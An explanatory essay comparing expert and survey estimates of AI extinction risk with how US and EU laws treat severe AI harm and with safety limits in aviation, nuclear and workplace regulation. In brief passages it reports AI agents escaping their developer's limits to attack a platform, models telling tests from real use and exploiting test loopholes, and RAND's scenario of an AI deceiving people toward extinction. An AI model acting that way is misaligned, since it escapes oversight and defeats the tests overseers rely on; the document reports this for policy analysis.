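# From expert estimates of AI extinction risk to law in the United States and Europe

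## The estimates, the terms and the bodies that make the rules

An extinction estimate is a person's or group's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People in the industry call it "p(doom)". Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered 25 percent when an interviewer asked him. Surveys of AI researchers have found typical answers of 5 to 10 percent.

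Over the same few years, Europe and the United States began to regulate the most capable AI models. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California enacted SB 53 in 2025, and New York enacted its RAISE Act at the end of that year. All three laws contain provisions on severe harm from AI, but none sets a maximum tolerable probability of extinction. Yet almost nobody would accept a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor, as Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The question is what happened to warnings of that size when lawmakers wrote the legislation.

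### Extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

Extinction, the easiest outcome to define, means that no humans are left. Permanent disempowerment leaves people alive, perhaps even comfortable, but never again able to decide their own future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, classes both as existential risks, together with a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove, because humanity would never recover from any of the three. The chapter defines catastrophic risks as those that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, but still allow recovery. Its historical examples are the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. US state laws use "catastrophic risk" for far smaller events.

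Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It can be small and temporary, as it was in 2026, when a group of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the limits OpenAI had set for them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the episode as background to Hinton's latest warnings. The International AI Safety Report, published some months before the attack, judged that current systems could not make humanity as a whole lose control, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). Loss of control would amount to permanent disempowerment only if it happened on that larger scale and nobody could reverse it.

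Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and most of the fears behind extinction estimates concern it rather than today's products. Frontier models, which regulators can already inspect, are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary now, so legislators who want to regulate frontier models have to define them by a feature they can measure.

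"Doom" covers several of these outcomes at once. Some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The difference can easily be as large as the disagreement between two experts. An AI takeover need not kill anyone, and AI could contribute to killing everyone without a takeover, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. The relation is therefore:

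P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given a takeover) + P(extinction without a takeover)

If a researcher puts the probability of takeover at 20 percent, thinks half of all takeovers would end in extinction, and ignores the other route to extinction, their probability of extinction is 10 percent. A colleague who says "10 percent" and means extinction agrees with them about that risk, but headlines quoting the two figures would make the first researcher look twice as alarmed.

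Time horizons cause a similar problem. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, a 10 percent chance within 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, while a 10 percent chance within ten years is about 1.05 percent a year, three times as much. An estimate with no time horizon cannot be converted to an annual risk.

Some estimates also depend on a condition. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), joined the company's board in September 2026. He wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happens. To compare this with Hinton's figure, we would need to know how likely Christiano thinks it is that developers will build it that way, and how likely he thinks those deaths would be if people lost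 control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, again without a number.

The optimism of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, comes with a different kind of condition. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he called the underlying risk "pretty high" but himself an optimist, because, he said, the higher the risk climbs, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. His optimism depends on people responding to the risk, so a legislator who cited it as a reason to do nothing would be arguing in a circle.

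### Individual estimates

Hinton has given similar probabilities for several different events. On BBC radio in December 2024, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity, with extinction possible within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. At a conference session in July 2025, which Digital Watch summarised in *Are we creating alien beings?*, he estimated a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. In an interview that Fortune reported, he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems would "take over", without giving a timeframe. In September 2026, the BBC asked him about a claim by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. He said 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible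 one, as quoted in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026).

In the same BBC interview, Hinton said that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or fewer, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Taken literally, a probability that stays near 10 percent while the period shrinks from 30 years to ten means that the yearly risk has tripled. Hinton probably does not intend anything so exact. He has called such figures gut feelings and wild guesses, and the stability of the number suggests that it reflects his level of worry more than a calculation. By November 2026, he spoke only of "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

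At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Amodei was asked about p(doom), a term he said he hates. He gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", Axios reported in *Amodei on AI* (2025). He named no time horizon and did not define the bad outcome. He gave the remaining 75 percent to things going "really, really well", so the 25 percent must include every outcome he considers less than very good. It therefore cannot serve as an estimate of extinction, though newspapers and websites have often used it as one.

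Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, like Hinton, holds the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In remarks that Fortune reported in October 2025, he said that major risks from AI models could appear within five to ten years, and perhaps sooner. He gave no probability of extinction, but said it would be so bad that even a 1 percent chance is "not acceptable". This is a judgment about how much risk to tolerate, which the AI statutes leave out, and it holds whether the true probability is 5 percent or 25.

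Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs and another Turing Award winner, is one of the sceptics. Scribner reported in September 2026 that LeCun considers any guess a wild one, but thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He gave no percentage or time frame. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, went further that month, calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, according to the CBS News article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) makes the related complaint that a percentage lends scientific authority to a claim that has no data behind it. She also inadvertently shows how quickly the terms of such estimates can get lost, quoting Hubinger's estimate as covering the next decade and then,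 a few lines later, presenting it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

The sceptics are right that nobody has measured the risk. There is no record of earlier superintelligences from which to count how many turned out badly, so every figure here is a degree of belief. This is true of low figures too, so LeCun's comparison with nuclear war is as much a guess as Hinton's 10 percent. According to Constantin, Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific. He said that someone who hears that a bus has a 10 percent chance of crashing does not board it. The analogy holds only if the 10 percent deserves some trust, and it leaves out what passengers lose by staying at home. But it does show why a person might act on a rough number without waiting for a precise one.

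### The Center for AI Safety statement of 2023

The most widely quoted expert warning gives no numerical estimate of the risk. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a single sentence of 22 words. The *Statement on AI Risk* called on the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The preamble was more than twice as long, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In it, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared that concern.

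Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also mentions the people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI and deep learning, professors from Chinese universities, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. One sitting member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu, also signed. The leaders of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, did not sign it.

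The statement was convenient for politicians. It takes about ten seconds to read aloud, and it sets an unfamiliar danger beside two that governments already have agencies and treaties for. Since the heads of the companies had signed it, an opponent could not easily dismiss it as hostility to the industry. The press release also included a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Most importantly, anyone could quote the statement without committing to anything, because it contains no probability, date, remedy or account of how extinction would happen. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, asked for measures including guardrails, new institutions and international cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but the statement people signed mentions none of these.

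The comparison also obscures the scale of the danger. Grey and Segerie place nuclear war and engineered pandemics among catastrophic risks, from which humanity could recover. A reader of the statement may reasonably think of a very bad disaster rather than human extinction, and a law designed for such disasters will seem adequate.

### How a warning can enter a law

A statute has to settle what the 2023 sentence leaves open. A warning from experts can pass into it through five parts.

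- A finding, in a US statute, or a recital, in an EU law, states why the legislature made the law. It imposes no duty, though courts may consult it when another clause is unclear. Modern British statutes seldom have an equivalent.
- A definition of harm fixes which events the law is about, for example a number of deaths, a sum of damage, or a loss of control over a model.
- A trigger is the measurable condition that brings a model or company under the rule. It may be the company's revenue, a capability that tests have revealed, or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP.
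- A duty is what the company must do or refrain from doing. Mild duties include publishing a safety framework, which is a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, asks for more. Licensing, under which nobody may build or release a model without the government's prior approval, is stricter again, and a ban is the strictest of all.
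- A penalty is what follows a breach, such as a fine, a court order or a prison sentence.

The warning can be lost at any of these points. Suppose a legislator cites Hinton's fear of an AI takeover in a bill's findings. If the bill defines harm only as deaths and damaged property, it doesn't cover a system that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone. If it applies only to companies with high revenue, it exempts a small company with a dangerous model. If it only requires companies to publish a plan, a company can comply with a poor one. The warning may also never reach the bill's text and appear only in the sponsor's speeches, which can win votes but have no legal force.

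Extinction fits badly into two of the five, the trigger and the penalty. A court must be able to check whether a trigger has been met, but no one can yet test a model for its probability of ending humanity. This is one reason legislators use proxies such as compute. Penalties normally follow the harm, but nobody would be left to impose them after an extinction, so a penalty meant to deter it must apply to earlier conduct, such as skipping a safety test or hiding its result. Grey and Segerie argue more generally that existential risks call for prevention, since no one can learn from the failure afterwards.

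### Who can legislate

In the United States, Congress makes federal law. The House of Representatives and the Senate must pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but cannot create new duties for private companies without authority from the Constitution or a statute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that often comes up in the debate, tests AI models but cannot pass laws.

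The fifty states can pass AI laws unless federal law overrides them, which is called preemption. A state law applies to companies that do business in the state even if their offices are elsewhere, so one large state can change how a developer behaves across the country. California has particular influence because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Congress can preempt state laws without putting any federal safety rule in their place.

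In the European Union, the European Commission proposes legislation. The European Parliament, which is directly elected, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, then amend and adopt it. The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies in every member state without a separate national statute. The Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

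The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, so the AI Act binds British companies only where they deal with the EU market. The UK Parliament can pass its own AI law if the House of Commons and the House of Lords both vote for it. Royal assent follows as a formality. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so if an individual member introduces a bill on superintelligence without the government's support, it will almost certainly run out of time.

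## What surveys of AI researchers measured

When politicians say that AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 or 10 percent, the number usually comes from one survey that 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, led the work. Other studies have asked other people similar questions, and their typical answers range from well under 1 percent to about 50 percent. Much of that spread comes from who answered and exactly what they were asked.

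### The 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, 18,459 of which worked. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. About 15 percent of the people contacted took part.

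The researchers gave different questions to randomly chosen groups to keep the questionnaire short and to test the effect of wording. Each respondent saw one of three questions on extinction. In the basic version, respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third added a limit of 100 years. In a separate question, the researchers asked almost all respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

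| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

None of the four questions was about extinction alone. Grace (2025) concedes in a methodological *FAQ* that nobody can tell from the answers how much probability respondents gave to extinction and how much to disempowerment, but she sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low. A headline that assigns the whole 5 percent to extinction is therefore probably wrong.

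The second row of the table is logically odd. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so the event in the second question cannot be more likely than the event in the first. Yet the second question's median was twice as high and its mean three points higher, a gap that chance does not easily explain. A smaller survey in 2022 found the same pattern. Apparently people find a danger more probable when the question describes how it would happen.

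Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, respondents moved their forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task from 2060 to 2047. Their estimates of extinction risk hardly changed, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of about 16 percent in both years. If respondents had based these estimates on how fast they thought AI was advancing, the estimates would probably have changed too, so they seem more likely to reflect a settled attitude to the technology.

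AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The group does not appear to have published them, so anyone who cites the survey in late 2026 is citing three-year-old opinions.

### Why the median is 5 percent and the mean is 16

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order of size, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. Suppose that eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15, 25, 45 and 70 percent. The median is the sixth answer, 5 percent, and the mean is 176 divided by 11, or 16 percent. If the highest answer changes from 70 to 100 percent, the mean rises to almost 19 percent, but the median is still 5 percent.

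The actual answers had a similar distribution. The middle 90 percent of the 1,321 replies to the basic question ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk (2026), who used the data as a comparison in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Because a probability must be between 0 and 100 percent, an answer can be at most 5 points below 5 percent but up to 95 points above it, which pulls the mean upwards.

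The median of 5 percent means that half of the researchers who answered said at least 5 percent. Reporting it as "researchers say 5 percent" is incorrect because that implies they agreed. The median would also be 5 percent if just under half had said zero, a few had said 5 and just under half had said 90, and the actual answers were closer to that split than to agreement. At least one in twenty respondents said zero, and at least one in twenty said 70 percent or more. Depending on the wording of the question, between 41 and 51 percent gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10 percent or higher.

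A legislator's choice between the mean and the median should depend on why respondents disagree. If all respondents are equally likely to be right, the mean is the better guide because it reflects how high each estimate is. If the very high answers come from haste or misreading, the median is safer because a few extreme answers barely affect it. Some respondents probably did misread questions. Grace and colleagues noticed suspiciously many answers of exactly 0 and 100 percent to a different question, about what drives AI progress. But no one has shown that misreading explains the high estimates of extinction risk.

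### Forecasters, safety leaders and other groups

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a four-month forecasting tournament in 2022. It recruited experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other global risks, together with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events no more than two years away. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes how the 169 participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. They could win prize money for accuracy and for persuasion.

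The median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with experts putting the chance of extinction from it at about 3 percent and superforecasters at 0.38 percent. A reader quotes the superforecasters' figure in the discussion below the announcement. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

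One explanation is that the experts were an unusual group. About 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out before the end. But superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting elections, wars and economic data, and it is unclear how far that skill carries over to a technology that does not exist yet. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, which had resolved by mid-2025, and reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that the two groups did about equally well. Their record so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either estimate, 3 percent or 0.38 percent.

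The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel does not cover extinction, but its results suggest that opinions have changed since these studies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months before, and that the superforecasters' views had changed more. A larger effect is not necessarily a worse one, and more than half of the experts expected AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

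People who work on the danger full time give far higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk and AI safety polled attendees, and 59 agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, the mean was 34 percent, and individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. At least one respondent put the chance of extinction itself below 10 percent but gave disempowerment a significant chance.

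Few people choose a career in AI safety if they think the risk is negligible, and this alone would raise the median among safety researchers. Audiences at events on AI risk are self-selected in the same way. Before one such public event at Harvard University, the audience's mean answer to a slightly modified version of Grace's basic question was 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). There is still a case for listening to safety specialists. Many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), so their low estimates may partly reflect unfamiliarity. In Grace's survey, the median was 9 percent among respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines and 5 percent among those who had thought little.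 The survey cannot show whether reflection raises people's estimates or worried people reflect more.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of catastrophe, which is easy to mistake for the chance of extinction. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts judged that if governments and companies carried on as before, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and copying themselves. Even with practical countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm and unemployment.

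In this study, a catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people are about one in 8,000 of those alive today, and a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. Grey and Segerie's threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, is about 800 times higher. The global collapse of democracy also qualified as a catastrophe in this study, so two experts who gave the same percentage may have had different events in mind. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study is useful for ranking risks, which was its purpose, but it does not estimate the probability of human extinction.

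For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed researchers without asking for probabilities. They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at about 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Of the researchers who were asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87 percent thought the benefits at least matched the risks.

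O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in politics and the media. The figure shows that few researchers worry most about extinction. But the question allowed only one worry, and a person can think extinction 10 percent likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. The team also counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, though most of the pessimists expect disaster to come mainly through loss of control. The two surveys agree more than their headline results suggest, because false information also ranked first when Grace and colleagues asked respondents to rate eleven worrying scenarios, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

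In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models Grace's basic question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied much less than humans' answers. The models' training data probably included published surveys, so their answers add no independent evidence about the risk.

### Objections to the numbers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, since not every researcher accepts this. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam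 took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

The results support Dietterich on one point but not another. The question with the assumption he disliked produced the lowest mean of the four, 9 percent, so the assumption does not seem to have inflated the answers. That question also required respondents to divide 100 percent among good and bad outcomes. When the researchers asked only about extinction and disempowerment, the mean was 16.2 percent. Asking about a single frightening outcome may well raise the estimates, at least among people inclined to give high ones, since the median was 5 percent both times. Naming a cause, as Van Erven suggested, might not lower the answers, since the only question that did so had the highest median.

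Grace answers Dietterich's broader complaint by saying that the public should know whether AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility, and that at least one survey should ask them. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty behind a probability. The second objection seems unfair to the paper, which reports the spread of answers at length, but it applies to many of the news stories about the paper.

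Selective response is a harder problem. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the worry in the field. Because 85 percent of the invited researchers did not respond, the replies alone cannot rule out any median for the whole group. In the survey's defence, Grace notes that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, and that only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that respondents who could barely remember thinking about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent, since people with so little interest are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn about the risk.

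This makes it improbable that activists produced the 5 percent, but it does not make the sample representative. Researchers in industry were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations 69 percent as likely, so the survey has relatively few of the people who build the leading models. The median was the same in industry and academia, which limits how far industry's low response rate could have skewed the result. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate than Grace's. They report 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who opened the survey, and the answers they analysed come from about 4.3 percent of those invited.

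Small changes in wording can also change forecasts a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do all *tasks* better than humans, and another group when they would be able to do all *occupations*. The first group gave even odds by 2047 and the second by 2116, although the two events are almost the same. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

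If AI researchers were as easily swayed, "5 percent" might mean little more than "very small". Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and has to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that the theory cannot explain the many answers of 10, 20 or 50 percent. Her reply is persuasive for those high answers, which can hardly all be failed attempts to express a tiny number, but less so for answers close to 5. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI researchers, which would settle more than asking them the old questions again.

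Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, whoever gives them. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of physics. Estimates of extinction risk from AI have neither basis, so they rest on personal judgment. No one can tell whose judgment is good, because forecasters build their records on frequent events, and those records are little evidence of skill at predicting rare or unprecedented ones. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, and opposed restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate could justify.

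Grace answers that governments cannot avoid guessing, because any decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on how dangerous they expect it to be. She would rather they relied on the openly stated guesses of thousands of informed people than on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She also thinks the survey refutes the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the risk seriously, even if its estimates are imprecise.

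Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. A law that set a maximum probability of disaster, as some safety standards do for aircraft and reactors, would need an estimate that different assessors could reproduce, and none of these surveys supplies one. The 2023 survey is good enough for a legislator who only wants to show that concern is widespread among researchers. Supporters of restrictions on development need something in between. They do not have to prove that the risk is exactly 5 percent, but they do have to believe that it is not as low as one in a million.

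### Assessments without a percentage

Governments have mostly turned to reviews of research rather than surveys of experts. The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February, reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Hinton, Dietterich and Narayanan served as senior advisers, and Kapoor belonged to the writing group. These people would find it hard to agree on a p(doom), but they could work on the same review of the evidence. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent any contributor's views.

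Bengio and colleagues group the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place loss of control among the malfunctions. They report that models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so the tests on which regulation would have to rely could miss a dangerous capability before release. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, but most such measures remain voluntary. Findings like these give lawmakers reasons for particular duties, such as outside testing or a binding framework, which an estimate of "5 percent" does not. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies, but say governments face an "evidence dilemma" about when to act.

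Such reviews go out of date quickly. The February edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, reported in May that an Anthropic model had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person just over three hours. The institute's expert panel had expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year.

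In a 2025 report, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government, examined whether AI could kill every human being with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or deliberate overheating of the climate. They found that all three would be extremely difficult because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet, but they could not rule extinction out. They did not estimate its probability. They concluded that, to succeed, an AI system would need extinction as a goal, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and the means to keep running without people to maintain it.

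A government can watch for these conditions, which it can't do with a percentage, and developers can test for some of them, such as skill at deception. RAND's question was narrower than the one in the surveys because it left out permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment may be much easier to bring about, since it would not require an AI system to have the goal of killing people or to keep running without human maintainers.

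## What a 5 or 10 percent risk would require under existing safety standards

Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and aircraft have decided how small a risk of death must be before they stop requiring more protection. Their limits don't bind AI developers, but they show what governments normally require of an industry that might kill people. Anyone who takes an estimate of 5 or 10 percent seriously can compare it with those limits.

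### Limits in other industries

The U.S. Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision is the best-known American attempt to say when a risk is large enough to regulate. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit for airborne benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody knows a safe level of exposure to a carcinogen, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve. The Court rejected the new limit, holding that OSHA must find a "significant" risk in the workplace before it issues a permanent standard, and that it had not done so.

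Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk. He thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant, and act on it, if regularly inhaling petrol vapour with 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Stevens added that the test was not "a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it did not need scientific certainty, and it could err on the side of overprotection if reputable scientific thought supported its assumptions. An industry witness had estimated no more than two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or 1 in 90,000 per worker each year. The Court did not say whether a risk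 of that size would be significant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1986 safety goals compare the danger from a reactor with the dangers people already face. The risk that a reactor accident promptly kills an average person living nearby should not exceed 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes. If accidents kill about 1 in 2,000 Americans a year and cancer about 1 in 500, the goals are roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. They are a policy statement, not a regulation, as the NRC notes in a later paper, but they have influenced its decisions on when existing plants must add safety measures.

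Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets the upper limit at an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the same upper limit and broadly acceptable level for the public near a British nuclear plant. An operator must reduce any risk above the upper limit almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major chemical hazards. In the middle band, the operator must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

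US rules for large aircraft, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require that a catastrophic equipment failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable failure as one not expected to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. The numerical target is one in a billion per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faulty aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the industry aimed for fewer than one. The target assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a fatal accident, so each may happen at most once in a billion hours.

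### Comparing the estimates with the limits

Most of these limits are annual, while extinction estimates cover decades. If the danger is the same every year, a total probability P over n years corresponds to an annual probability h:

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

If the risk is the same every year, a 5 percent risk over 100 years, the median answer to one of the questions in Grace's survey, is about 0.05 percent a year, or 1 in 1,950. A 10 percent risk within ten years, close to what Hubinger claimed and what Hinton called not unreasonable, is about 1 percent a year, or 1 in 95.

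Each value in the table is an annual risk divided by a limit, so a value above 1 means the risk exceeds that limit. The last two columns repeat the calculation assuming the true risk is a hundred times lower.

| Limit | 5% in 100 years | 10% in 10 years | 0.05% in 100 years | 0.1% in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK workers: 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| UK public: 1 in 10,000 a year | 5 | 105 | 0.05 | 1 |
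| Aviation: 1 in a billion an hour | 59 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 11 |
| UK "broadly acceptable": 1 in a million a year | 510 | 10,500 | 5 | 100 |
| NRC accident goal: about 1 in 2 million a year | 1,030 | 21,000 | 10 | 200 |

These results assume that the whole estimate is a risk of death, although Grace's question also covered disempowerment. If only half of the 5 percent is extinction, the values in that column halve. The results also assume that everyone faces the same risk and that it is spread evenly over time, although it would probably be low until superintelligence exists and much higher afterwards. The aviation figures assume that AI is one possible failure of an aircraft that stays in the air all year.

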